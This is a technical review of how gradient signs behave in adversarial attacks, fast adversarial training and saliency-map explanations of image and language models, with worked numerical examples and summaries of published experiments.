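*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a different account, in which success depends on recovering from a collapse. In its experiment, every sign step started from the unchanged image, and training switched to PGD for a few batches of images whenever a collapse occurred. The network collapsed and recovered several times and still ended up robust, whereas training with a random start and no switch to PGD failed after about 15,000 batches. This account is compatible with the earlier one, which concerns what causes a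 collapse.

Neither explanation accounts for all the results. On ImageNet with ε = 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random-start version collapsed after three epochs but the plain sign step did not, the reverse of their CIFAR-10 result. They ran this experiment only once because of the computing cost. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews several later fixes and concludes that they do not adequately explain the mechanism.

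### Signs against raw gradients over several steps

PGD handles curvature by recomputing the gradient at each step, but it normally uses only the gradient's signs. *Rethinking PGD Attack* tested whether taking the signs is necessary by comparing three ways of searching for the largest loss within ε = 8/255, using the CIFAR-10 test images and a ResNet-18 trained to resist PGD. The first was ordinary PGD with sign steps. The second replaced the signs with the raw gradient, multiplied by a constant, and clipped the total change to the budget after every step. The third also added up raw gradients but left the running total unclipped, using a clipped copy only to compute the next gradient and produce the final result. Lower robust accuracy means a better search.

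| Search | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | After 7 | Pixels at the limit after 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign steps | 65.51% | 52.80% | 46.74% | 43.84% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradients, clipped at each step | 58.74% | 50.36% | 46.70% | 44.98% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Raw gradients, accumulated | 55.65% | 47.58% | 45.14% | 43.40% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

After seven steps, the raw-gradient search that clipped its running total at each step did 1.35 percentage points worse than the sign search. Leaving the running total unclipped improved the raw-gradient search by 1.66 points, which put it ahead of the sign search. Since both raw-gradient searches use the same kind of gradient, most of the original gap must come from the repeated clipping.

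Clipping at each step erases the size of the gradient wherever a pixel hits the limit. Suppose the first gradient, multiplied by the step size, would move a pixel by +5ε, and the next three would each move it by −0.7ε. With clipping at each step, the pixel goes to ε, then 0.3ε, then −0.4ε, then −ε, so three small steps reverse one about seven times as large as any of them. If the steps are instead added without clipping and only the resulting pixel value is clipped, the total goes from 5ε to 4.3ε, 3.6ε and 2.9ε, and the pixel stays at +ε.

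Clipping also makes the step size hard to choose. A small multiplier leaves pixels with weak gradients close to where they started, and *Rethinking PGD Attack* found many pixels whose changes stayed near zero. A large multiplier makes pixels with strong gradients jump back and forth between their limits. Measurements from the seventh step are consistent with this. Raw gradients with repeated clipping moved the average pixel the most, by 0.0048, but made the least progress. Signs moved it by 0.0032 and accumulated raw gradients by 0.0017.

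Those measurements do not fit well with the paper's explanation that signs succeed because they change the pixels more at each step. The explanation relies on a theorem that gives an upper bound on how much a step can increase the loss in a network with one hidden layer. The bound grows with the change in the pixels, but that does not imply that larger changes produce larger increases in loss. The share of pixels at the limit does not decide the outcome either. Accumulated raw gradients left 29.4% of pixels short of the limit, compared with 13.1% for signs, and still reached the lowest robust accuracy. The pixels short of the limit presumably had small derivatives, so changing them further would have added little to the loss.

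#### The first step is not a fair one-step test

After one step, both raw searches are well ahead of the sign search. This doesn't contradict the linear argument, because the sign search started from a random point and the raw searches from the unchanged image. With a uniformly random start and a sign step of size ε, the average pixel moves only 0.75ε from its original value in the direction of its gradient's sign, so the expected linear gain is three quarters of that from the same step starting at the unchanged image. The step sizes also differed, because the researchers tuned them separately for each search. Only 31.7% of pixels had reached the limit after the first sign step, whereas a full step of ε from the unchanged image would have taken nearly all of them there.

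After seven steps, the starting point makes little difference. Sign steps reached 43.20% from a random start and 43.27% from the unchanged image, while raw gradients clipped at each step reached 44.65% and 44.49%. The seven-step comparison is therefore much fairer than the one-step one, although it still depends on how the step sizes were tuned.

#### Results on other networks

*Rethinking PGD Attack* repeated the seven-step test in 19 combinations of adversarially trained network, dataset and budget. In four of them, raw gradients clipped at each step left lower robust accuracy than signs did, which means they made the stronger attack. Three of the four were CIFAR-100 networks with ε = 16/255, though the difference in one of these, 14.40% against 14.45%, is smaller than the variation between runs. The fourth was an ImageNet ResNet-50 with ε = 4/255, where robust accuracy was 28.56% under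 raw gradients and 29.0% under signs. Where signs made the stronger attack, the gap was sometimes much larger. On one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with ε = 16/255, robust accuracy was 19.11% under clipped raw gradients and 14.19% under signs.

Accumulated raw gradients beat signs by at most 1.15 points in 17 of the 19 combinations and tied in the other two. The advantage shrinks as the number of steps rises. Using accumulated raw gradients for the first two steps of a well-tuned 100-step search lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.33 points. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, with ε = 8/255 and ten steps, signs did slightly better, misleading the network on 99.97% of images, compared with 99.30% for accumulated raw gradients.

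The differences were far larger when the searches supplied the images for adversarial training. With five steps per image, switching from signs to accumulated raw gradients raised a ResNet's robust accuracy from 29.32% to 44.67%, while accuracy on unchanged images fell from 84.41% to 76.35%. But the baselines were weak, with the ResNet reaching only 38.15% when trained with ten sign steps. Wong and colleagues used the same budget and a harsher test, and got 50.69% from a ResNet-18 trained with seven sign steps. The networks and training schedules differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that better training with signs would have removed much of the apparent gain.

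### The argument from direction

*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* objects that taking signs turns each step away from the gradient. This objection depends on comparing steps of equal ℓ2 length, although the budget limits the max norm. In a search made of many short steps, the raw gradient can still have an advantage for a while. A raw step with the same ℓ2 length as a sign step of size α moves the pixels with the largest gradients by more than α. The budget allows this while each pixel's total change stays below ε, so raw steps increase the loss faster at first. The pixels with large gradients then reach their limits when those with small gradients have barely moved.

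Suppose the loss is linear with the four-pixel gradient from earlier, (0.6, −0.3, 0.08, 0.02), and the search takes ten steps with α = 0.01 and a total budget of 0.1 per pixel. After five steps, raw-gradient steps have raised the loss by 0.068 and sign steps by 0.050. Sign steps are ahead from the ninth step, and after the tenth they have raised the loss by 0.100, the most possible within the budget, compared with 0.089 for raw-gradient steps. The untargeted experiments in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* also use ten steps of ε/10, a schedule under which sign steps on a linear loss end exactly at the corner where the loss is largest.

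The paper acknowledges that clipping in the last few steps shortens the raw step and turns it away from the gradient, which it says complicates the comparison at that point. It resolves this by arguing that the clipped raw step is still closer in direction to the gradient than the sign step is. This is true in the four-pixel example, where the cosine between the total change and the gradient is 0.96 for the raw search and 0.74 for the sign search. But the raw search still raises the loss less, because its total change has a length of only 0.136, compared with 0.2 for the sign search.

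Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) raise a related objection in *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack*. With two pixels, the sign function allows movement in only eight directions, so a path of sign steps can miss the point of highest loss. That paper and *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* each illustrate this with a drawing in which the highest loss lies inside the budget and repeated sign steps overshoot it. The objection would be serious if the loss of real networks usually had this shape.

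Sign steps probably don't miss the largest loss by favoring corners of the perturbation budget. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, the usual loss is a convex function of the input, so if the whole budget fell inside one region, the highest loss would be at a corner. Real budgets cross many regions, so this argument doesn't prove the same for them. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion pushed every PGD result to a corner during training and found no loss of robustness, which is consistent with this. The objection to sign steps is stronger partway through a search, when the gradient is still changing and the direction of each step affects which corner the search reaches.

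#### Gains on a second network

The experiments in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* mostly test transfer, meaning whether a change computed from one network's gradient also misleads another network, rather than how well sign steps find the largest loss. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images and changes of up to 16 levels out of 255. Sign steps and raw steps computed on Inception v3 both misled that network on 100% of images. On a second network, Inception v4, sign steps succeeded on 29.4% of images and raw steps of equal length on 41.9%.

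A result of 100% for both methods does not show which one reached the higher loss. Better transfer does not imply a higher loss on the first network either, because a change can raise that loss further by exploiting quirks that the second network does not share. The transfer gains were also uneven. When each step combined the current gradient with those of earlier steps, raw steps of equal length gave no noticeable improvement on ordinarily trained networks. A second version that chose the multiplier differently did better, but the researchers had set its constant based on success rates on the other networks.

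*Rethinking PGD Attack* reports transfer rates that at first seem to contradict these results. With the same budget and number of steps, changes computed on an ImageNet ResNet-50 misled a DenseNet-121 on 77.58% of images when they came from signs, but on only 42.76% when they came from raw gradients clipped at each step. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* also clips at each step, but an important difference is that it first rescales every gradient to a fixed length, while *Rethinking PGD Attack* used one multiplier for all images.

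Rescaling may well explain the conflict. Gradient sizes vary from image to image, so a single multiplier makes the step too short for some images and too long for others. The sign function removes this variation, regardless of its effect on the direction. Yuan and colleagues took a similar view and trained a separate network to choose the multiplier for each image and step. Signs may therefore outperform unscaled raw gradients partly because their steps have a predictable length, which rescaling can also give raw gradients.

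### How many signs have to be right

*Rethinking PGD Attack* says that Agarwal, Singh and Vatsa (2020) directly compared sign and magnitude in a single step. According to its summary, signs did much better than raw gradients, and magnitudes alone could not produce a successful change. The linear formula predicts both results. A step along |g| brightens every pixel, even where that lowers the loss, so the expected gain is zero if positive and negative derivatives balance. Agarwal and colleagues also found that moving images against the gradient considerably reduced classification errors. A locally linear loss would give this result too, provided it is the loss for the correct label.

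To test how much of the sign map matters, Ilyas and colleagues kept a chosen share of the signs correct, set the rest to +1 or −1 at random, and took one step with ε = 0.05 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they kept a randomly selected 20% of the signs correct, the network misclassified more than 60% of the photographs.

Only 20% of the signs were deliberately set to match the gradient, but about half of the random signs also matched by chance, bringing the total to roughly 60%. In the linear approximation, the random signs contribute nothing on average, and the expected gain is 0.2·ε·‖g‖₁, a fifth of the full sign step's. That was enough to change the network's answer for many images. The misclassification rate also appears to include photographs that the network already got wrong.

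Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the test on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, excluding images that the networks already misclassified. This left 987, 962 and 792 of the 1,000 images in each set. When the signs were correct for the 30% of input values with the largest derivatives, about 70% of these images were misclassified on all three datasets.

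Choosing the derivatives with the largest magnitudes helps because they contribute most to ‖g‖₁. If the gradient's entries followed a zero-mean Gaussian distribution, the largest 30% by magnitude would supply about 58% of the full linear gain. If all entries had the same magnitude, any 30% of them would supply 30% of it. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that the magnitudes in their networks were fairly similar, and Ilyas and colleagues reported that loss gradients are not sparse. Both findings are evidence against the possibility, suggested by bright isolated pixels in some saliency maps, that a few pixels usually account for most of the gradient.

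These experiments measured how often an undefended network changes its answer, a cruder measure than the loss. A fifth of the maximum gain may be more than enough to change the answers of an easily misled network, but far too little for one trained to resist such changes. The tolerance for wrong signs also depends on how the perturbation is limited. When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly limited the ℓ2 norm instead of the max norm, the partly random sign maps misled the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks much less often.

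## What a map of signs keeps and loses as an explanation

For each pixel, sign(g) shows only whether brightening or darkening it slightly would raise the output. In the running example, the map (+1, −1, +1, +1) means that the score rises if the first, third and fourth pixels get slightly brighter and the second gets slightly darker. That is enough for a sign step, but a reader who wants an explanation usually also wants to know which pixels matter most, and sign(g) doesn't show that.

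### What the signs keep

Applying any increasing function h to the output s, such as multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the sign map unchanged, because the chain rule multiplies every derivative by the same positive number, h′(s). A probability and its logarithm therefore have identical sign maps, even when the probability is so close to 0 or 1 that its gradient has almost vanished. The map fails only if the computer rounds the derivatives to exactly zero.

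Changing the units of an input value doesn't affect the signs either. For its tests on CIFAR images, *Attribution Mask* (2021) divided the red, green and blue values by 0.267, 0.256 and 0.276. Dividing a value by a number multiplies the raw derivative with respect to that value by the same number, so blue gains about 8% on green for reasons unrelated to the network. That distortion is small, but for a model whose inputs are age in years and income in dollars, a change of units could reverse the ranking by raw gradient without changing any signs.

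The sign map is also unaffected by outliers, so it doesn't need a cap like the one Smilkov and colleagues put on their largest gradients. In the running example, the first pixel's share of the total absolute value falls from 60% in the raw gradient to 25% in the sign map. But taking the sign also raises the fourth pixel's share from 2% to 25%.

Colour causes a further difficulty because each pixel has three derivatives, and so three signs. Suppose the derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.5, −0.1 and −0.1. Brightening all three channels by the same small amount raises the output, because the derivatives sum to +0.3, even though two of the three signs are negative. When the signs differ, a reader needs the sizes of the derivatives to tell whether brightening the whole pixel raises or lowers the output.

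### No order for a masking test

Insertion and deletion scores require a ranking of the pixels. In the running example, setting the first pixel to zero switches the ReLU unit off and lowers the score from 0.26 to 0. Setting the fourth to zero lowers the score only to 0.24, and setting the third to zero changes nothing because its value is already 0. The raw gradient ranks the first pixel highest. In the sign map all three have the value +1, so a program that breaks ties at random removes the decisive pixel first only a third of the time, and the average score after one removal is 0.17 instead of 0. Breaking ties by position in the array is worse in one respect, because the result then depends on where the object is.

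Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, mask pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first. They plot the logit of the predicted class for each order and use the area between the two curves as the map's fidelity. A random order has an expected fidelity of zero. The absolute values of a sign map would too, unless some derivatives were exactly zero, because every pixel would have the same value.

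A map of signs ranks input values only crudely, placing every +1 ahead of every −1. If half the derivatives for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image are positive, each group contains about 75,000 unranked input values. This crude ranking might still be useful. On a ResNet-50 trained on food photographs with randomly blacked-out pixels, Brocki and Chung measured a fidelity of 24.8 when they ranked pixels by the magnitude of gradient times input, and 66.0 when they also used the sign. It is unknown how much of that gain a ranking by sign alone would give, because every map in the comparison kept its magnitudes.

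There appears to be no published faithfulness test of a pure sign map, and no controlled study of whether one helps people understand a prediction better. Llorente and colleagues found little research on what the sign means in saliency maps of any kind. The "signed input gradients" tested in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) and the "Gradient * Sign-of-Input" proposed in *Attribution Mask* both multiply the raw gradient by the sign of the pixel's own value. Despite their names, neither is a pure sign map, because the gradient keeps its size and the pixels keep their ranking.

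The human evidence is equally indirect. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 people how sufficient and trustworthy various saliency maps seemed, but the maps showed raw gradients. The closest thing to a judgment of sign maps is still Goodfellow and colleagues' remark, about one linear model, that a person would not readily connect a pattern of signs with 3s and 7s.

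### How easily a sign flips

When a derivative shifts from +0.001 to −0.001, a signed map of the raw gradient hardly changes. If the largest derivative is 0.6, as in the running example, the shift is about 0.3% of that. In the sign map, the same shift moves the pixel from one end of the scale to the other.

The gradient is exact for a fixed network and a fixed image, but it becomes noisy when the image changes in ways that no viewer would notice or care about. When Smilkov and colleagues shifted an image imperceptibly, the derivatives at a single pixel varied by a considerable fraction of the largest entry in the whole gradient. Variations of that size also disturb a raw map, but they affect a sign map more, because any pixel whose typical derivative is small compared with the variations will keep changing sign.

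Suppose a pixel's derivative has a true value μ and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) gives the chance that the observed sign is right as

½ + ½·erf(|μ| / (√2·σ)) = Φ(|μ|/σ).

Here erf is the error function, and Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the noise is ten times the true value, Φ(0.1) is 0.54 and the sign is wrong about 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The result hardly depends on the noise being normally distributed. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) proves an upper limit on the error rate for any symmetric noise with a single peak.

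| True value divided by noise | Wrong signs, Gaussian noise | Upper limit, any symmetric single-peaked noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46.0% | 47.1% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 21.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

Both papers study training, where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights and is noisy because it is estimated on a small batch of data. The same arithmetic applies to any noisy number, but neither paper measured how noisy input gradients are. *Enhancing SignSGD* (2026) concludes that, in training, a sign carries little information about the gradient's direction where noise dominates.

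These errors matter much less to an attacker than to someone reading the map. In the running example, a wrong sign at the fourth pixel barely reduces the gain from a sign step, but it makes a quarter of the map wrong. Such errors occur mainly at pixels with small derivatives, which a reader can't identify from the sign map.

#### Where signs are the steadier choice

Bhusal and colleagues analyse stability with a single-layer model, f(x) = H(w·x), whose gradient is H′(w·x)·w. They prove that between two images the gradient changes by at most the largest absolute value of H″, times ‖w‖₂², times the distance between the images. The more sharply H curves, the more the gradient can change. But if H is strictly increasing, with H′ always positive, the gradient has the same signs as w at every image, so the sign map never changes. The raw gradient changes only by a common factor, which disappears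 when the map is rescaled for display. The model therefore leaves out the instability that matters for sign maps, in which some derivatives cross zero while others don't.

Once a network has several units, the derivative at a pixel can change sign. To first order, a small change δ to the image alters the derivative at pixel i by (Hδ)ᵢ, where H is now the matrix of second derivatives. The sign flips if this shift has the opposite sign to the derivative and a larger magnitude. Lower curvature should therefore make both kinds of map more stable. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, prove under idealised assumptions that training with a higher learning rate leads to lower expected curvature with respect to the input. They wanted to keep raw-gradient explanations stable when someone deliberately disturbs the image,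 and they did not count sign flips.

#### Pixels that should be blank

A sign map is blank only where the derivative is exactly zero. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, checked whether irrelevant pixels get a zero gradient. They replaced the upper left 10 by 10 pixels of every CIFAR-10 training image with random values and trained a convolutional network on the result. The corner could not help with classification, and accuracy on test images did not change significantly, but the saliency maps were still non-zero in that corner.

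An absolute map can show such pixels faintly, but a sign map would show them as brightly as the most important pixel on the object. Kim and colleagues attribute these pixels to units that let irrelevant features through on the forward pass. They also observed that small background gradients in the later layers grow as backpropagation multiplies them on the way to the input. They caution that their experiment doesn't prove that all the speckle in saliency maps is irrelevant.

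One could blank every pixel whose derivative is smaller in magnitude than some threshold and show signs for the rest. With a threshold of 0.05, the running example becomes (+1, −1, +1, 0). The map depends on the sizes of the derivatives again, and it still jumps, but at the threshold. If a derivative falls from 0.051 to 0.049, its pixel changes from +1 to 0.

### Averaging signs over noisy copies

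Smilkov and colleagues' remedy for unstable gradients, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to each of many copies of the image, computes the raw gradient of each copy and averages the results. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best in their pictures, and they saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. Sarpong and Commey explain that the average is the gradient of a smoothed version of the model, in which each output is a Gaussian-weighted average over nearby images.

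The same procedure works with signs. Let a pixel's derivative vary across the noisy copies with mean μ and standard deviation σ. This σ is the spread of the derivative, which is a different quantity from the noise added to the image. The sign is +1 when the derivative is positive and −1 when it is negative, so the expected average is the chance of the first minus the chance of the second. If the derivative follows a Gaussian distribution, the result is

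Φ(μ/σ) − Φ(−μ/σ) = 2Φ(μ/σ) − 1.

This result is derived from the Gaussian assumption, not measured. It turns a two-valued map into one that grades consistency on a scale from −1 to +1. The following made-up spreads for the running example illustrate this.

| Pixel | Average derivative μ | Spread σ | μ/σ | Average sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.68 |
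| 3 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.68 |

The first pixel has the largest average derivative but the weakest average sign. The third has the strongest average sign because its derivative almost never changes sign, although its average derivative is less than a seventh of the first's. The second and fourth have equally strong average signs, although their average derivatives differ by a factor of 15. The two measures would rank the pixels the same way only if every pixel's derivative had the same spread.

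Without the Gaussian assumption, the average derivative and the average sign can point in opposite directions. If a derivative is −0.1 in nine copies out of ten and +2 in the tenth, the average derivative is +0.11 and the average sign is −0.8. Each copy counts equally in the average sign, so a rare large value can't outweigh the others. That is an advantage if the rare value is a quirk of the network, but not if it comes from the one case in which the pixel matters.

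Averaging signs also takes more copies than averaging raw gradients. With 50 copies, the average sign of a pixel with no preferred direction has a standard error of 0.14, so values between about -0.28 and 0.28 are hard to tell from chance. A pixel whose noise is ten times its true derivative has an expected average sign of 0.08. It takes about 630 copies for that value to equal two standard errors, compared with 400 for an average of raw gradients.

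#### The nearest published test

No test of signs averaged over noisy copies of one image seems to have appeared in print. The closest relative comes from brain imaging. Gómez-Verdejo, Parrado-Hernández and Tohka (2019), in *Sign-Consistency Based Variable Importance for Machine Learning in Brain Imaging*, wanted to know which voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) separate patients from healthy people. They trained 10,000 linear support vector machines, each on a random half of the subjects. A linear classifier has one weight per voxel, and these weights are its input gradient. If p is the share of the classifiers in which a voxel's weight is positive, the voxel's importance is

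I = 2·|p − 0.5|.

Except when weights are exactly zero, this is the absolute value of the average sign. As the derivation above suggests, it is meant to distinguish weights with a consistent sign from those without one. Neighbouring voxels carry overlapping information, so their weights can vary erratically between training sets, and a weight that changes sign half the time is not reliable evidence about the disease.

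Gómez-Verdejo and colleagues also provide a significance test. The random halves used to train the 10,000 classifiers share many subjects, so the classifiers provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent ones would. With the correction for this overlap, a voxel passes at the 5% level only if its weight has the same sign in roughly 95% of the classifiers. If the classifiers were independent, 51% would be enough. The researchers report that the measure improved on earlier significance tests for such weights.

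This is encouraging for averaged signs in general, but the classifiers were linear, and the variation came from resampling the training subjects. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, so adding noise to a scan would not have changed the gradient. In deep image networks, the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, and averaged signs have yet to be compared with averaged raw gradients there.

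### Networks with sparse gradients

Losing the sizes of the derivatives matters more after adversarial training. Training under a max-norm budget acts roughly like adding a penalty of ε·‖g‖₁. Shrinking any derivative by a given amount lowers this penalty equally, whatever the derivative's size. In the running example, cutting the fourth derivative from 0.02 to 0 lowers ‖g‖₁ by 0.02, and so does cutting the first from 0.60 to 0.58. Under an ℓ2 budget the penalty is ε·‖g‖₂, and the same two cuts lower ‖g‖₂ by 0.0003 and 0.018, so removing small derivatives barely reduces the penalty. Max-norm training should therefore produce a sparse gradient, with a few large entries and many near zero.

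Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, turn this rough argument into a theorem for two-class networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. As the training set and the hidden layer grow, and the budget ε and the strength of weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) shrink at matched rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest achievable risk. If several classifiers reach that risk, the limit is one that minimises, among them, the average ℓ1 norm of its input gradient plus a measure of its complexity. The theorem's training objective exactly matches that of standard adversarial training only for particular losses, and the proof does not extend to deep networks.

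Measurements on trained networks mostly point the same way.

| Network and data | Measure | Standard training | Max-norm adversarial training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, frogs and ships from CIFAR-10 | Hoyer | 0.12 | 0.20 | Lunk and colleagues |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Gini | 0.54 | 0.74 | Bhusal and colleagues |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Gini | 0.49 | 0.68 | Bhusal and colleagues |
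| ResNet, ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | Gini | 0.51 | 0.53 | Bhusal and colleagues |

Both measures are 0 when all entries have the same size, and they approach or reach 1 when only one entry is nonzero. If the gradient were spread equally over a share q of the pixels and were 0 elsewhere, the Gini index would be 1 − q, so the rise on Fashion-MNIST is like the gradient shrinking from 46% of the pixels to 26%. The running example has an index of 0.49, the same as the CIFAR-10 network after standard training. The change on ImageNette is slight, possibly because Bhusal and colleagues trained that network with a budget of 1/255, compared with 0.1 for the other two.

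The Hoyer score is (√D − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)/(√D − 1), where g is the gradient and D is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images, this is almost exactly 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign map. The rise from 0.12 to 0.20 therefore means that this angle grew from about 28° to about 37°. This is a moderate change, and a gradient with independent Gaussian entries would also score about 0.20.

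Lunk and colleagues also found that the score rises with the training budget in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. When they trained the ResNet-18 against ℓ2 changes instead, the score stayed level or fell slightly. This supports their claim that the sparsity comes from the max norm, not from adversarial training itself.

#### The clearest raw maps make the poorest sign maps

Lunk and colleagues plotted the gradient sizes of an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 1/255 and found that most were extremely close to zero but not exactly zero. An absolute map shows these pixels as a dark background around a clear outline. Taking signs would turn each of them into +1 or −1 and hide the outline. A sign map therefore seems to differ most from the raw map where the raw map is clearest. Training under a max-norm limit, which is the limit that makes the sign step optimal, also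 produces the networks whose maps lose the most when only the signs are kept.

This is an inference, and nobody appears to have published the pictures that would confirm it. A robust network's background signs might form large smooth regions instead of speckle, and a reader could then still make out shapes. The 37° angle also comes from a small network with one hidden layer.

Ranking tests lend the inference some support. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* ranks pixels by gradient size, masks them by rank and retrains the model. On Fashion-MNIST, rankings from fully connected networks with standard training were no better than random, so discarding the sizes would have lost no useful ranking information. Rankings from adversarially trained networks of the same type were clearly better than random, so the sizes of their gradients did contain useful information.

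It is harder to predict whether adversarial training makes the signs themselves more stable. Bhusal and colleagues found that, after adversarial training, raw maps changed less when noise was added to the image, but changed more relative to the change in the logits. Their score for this relative change (lower is better) rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST. A sign's reliability depends on the ratio of the derivative to its fluctuations. Adversarial training shrinks the derivatives and probably the fluctuations, and neither of these studies measured the ratio pixel by pixel.

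### Token embeddings in language models

A language model's input is a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model represents each token by an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the input gradient has one derivative for each number. The signs of these derivatives are as easy to compute as the signs for pixels, but they don't have a comparable meaning.

A larger pixel value means more light, but a single coordinate of an embedding usually has no fixed meaning. Suppose the model's first step is to multiply the embedding by a matrix of weights. If we reversed the sign of the seventh coordinate in every token's embedding, along with the weights that multiply it, the model's outputs would stay the same but the derivative for that coordinate would change sign. The sign therefore reflects an arbitrary choice in how the model stores its tokens. The derivative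 also describes a small change that no one can make to the input, because raising one coordinate slightly almost never produces the embedding of another token.

Explanations of language models therefore combine the coordinates into one number per token. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) does this with integrated gradients, which follows a straight line from a neutral embedding, such as all zeros, to the token's actual embedding. The method multiplies each coordinate's total change by the average derivative for that coordinate along the line, then adds the products to get the token's score. Reversing a coordinate changes the sign of both factors, so their product stays the same.

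The signs of the derivatives can't replace this sum. Suppose a token has three coordinates, with changes from the neutral embedding of (0.5, −1, 0.2) and average derivatives of (0.4, 0.3, −0.5). The products are 0.2, −0.3 and −0.1, so the token's score is −0.2, although two of the three derivatives are positive.

The sign of the total has a meaning relative to the chosen neutral embedding. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference between the log-probabilities of a preferred and an undesirable answer to individual tokens, so a token with a positive score pushes the model toward the preferred answer. They checked this on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Removing the most negative tokens substantially increased the models' preference for the desired answer, and removing the most positive ones reduced it. Choosing which tokens to remove required the sizes of the scores as well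 as their signs. The sizes are also needed in the text experiments in *GRAINS*, which use the three most positive and three most negative tokens.

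## Whether a positive or negative gradient means evidence for or against

A positive derivative at a pixel means that brightening the pixel slightly would raise the score. Deciding whether the pixel's current value is evidence for the class requires comparing the score with what it would be if the pixel had some other value, called the baseline. The gradient doesn't provide that comparison, but people who look at saliency maps often treat a positive derivative as evidence for the class anyway.

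For a linear function, the contribution of pixel i relative to a baseline x′ is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·gᵢ.

A pixel's contribution has the same sign as its derivative if the pixel is brighter than its baseline, and the opposite sign if it is darker. Gradient times input is the special case where the baseline is black. The table applies three baselines to the running example, where x = (0.5, 0.2, 0, 1) and g = (0.6, −0.3, 0.08, 0.02). The miniature network is linear between each baseline and the image, so the contributions add up exactly to the difference in score between the two.

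| Baseline for every pixel | Contributions | Score minus baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | (0.30, −0.06, 0, 0.02) | 0.26 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | (0, 0.09, −0.04, 0.01) | 0.06 |
| White (1) | (−0.30, 0.24, −0.08, 0) | −0.14 |

The second pixel's derivative is −0.3 in every row. Its value of 0.2 is slightly brighter than black, which lowers the score by 0.06, and much darker than white, which raises it by 0.24. The pixel therefore counts against the class in the first row and for it in the other two, although the network and the image are the same in all three.

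When pixels interact, the baseline also affects how the attribution is divided between them. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where both derivatives are +1. Integrated gradients averages each derivative along the line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies it by that input's change from the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. Sarpong and Commey consider both results valid because each is for a different comparison.

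### A light digit and a dark one

A white digit on black and the same digit in black on white have the same shape, so a classifier that recognises shapes should find the same evidence in both. Suppose that a is the brightness of the digit's strokes, b is the brightness of the ground, and a network with two ReLU units measures the contrast between them:

s = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a).

The first unit responds to light strokes and the second to dark ones.

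| | Light digit (a = 0.9, b = 0.1) | Dark digit (a = 0.1, b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Derivative for the strokes | +1 | −1 |
| Strokes' contribution, black baseline | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Strokes' contribution, white baseline | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Strokes' contribution, baseline of the ground's own shade | +0.8 | +0.8 |

Both derivatives are correct, because brightening light strokes increases the contrast and brightening dark ones reduces it. But the −1 is not evidence against the digit, since the dark strokes are the only reason the score is above zero.

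A fixed baseline doesn't solve the problem either. Relative to black, the dark strokes count slightly against the digit, and the light background around them gets a credit of 0.9. Only the last baseline, a blank image in each image's own background colour, gives the same answer for both images, but it requires knowing which pixels are background.

The reversal depends on the network having learned both kinds of digit. If it had seen only light digits in training, it might have only the first unit. The dark digit would then have a score of zero and a gradient of zero. A positive derivative at the strokes would reliably accompany evidence for the class.

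### Keeping signs on MNIST and dropping them on ImageNet

Researchers commonly keep the gradient's sign in saliency maps for MNIST and take absolute values for ImageNet. Smilkov and colleagues explained that MNIST digits are always white, so a positive gradient indicates a positive signal for the class. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, and suggested that the gradient's direction depends on context there because many recognition tasks should give the same answer whatever the colour or lighting. For example, the gradient would be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a darker background.

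The contrast network behaves as this explanation predicts. The evidence for the practice itself is weaker, because Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye and described quantitative evaluation as an unsolved problem. A clearer map may not be more faithful to the network.

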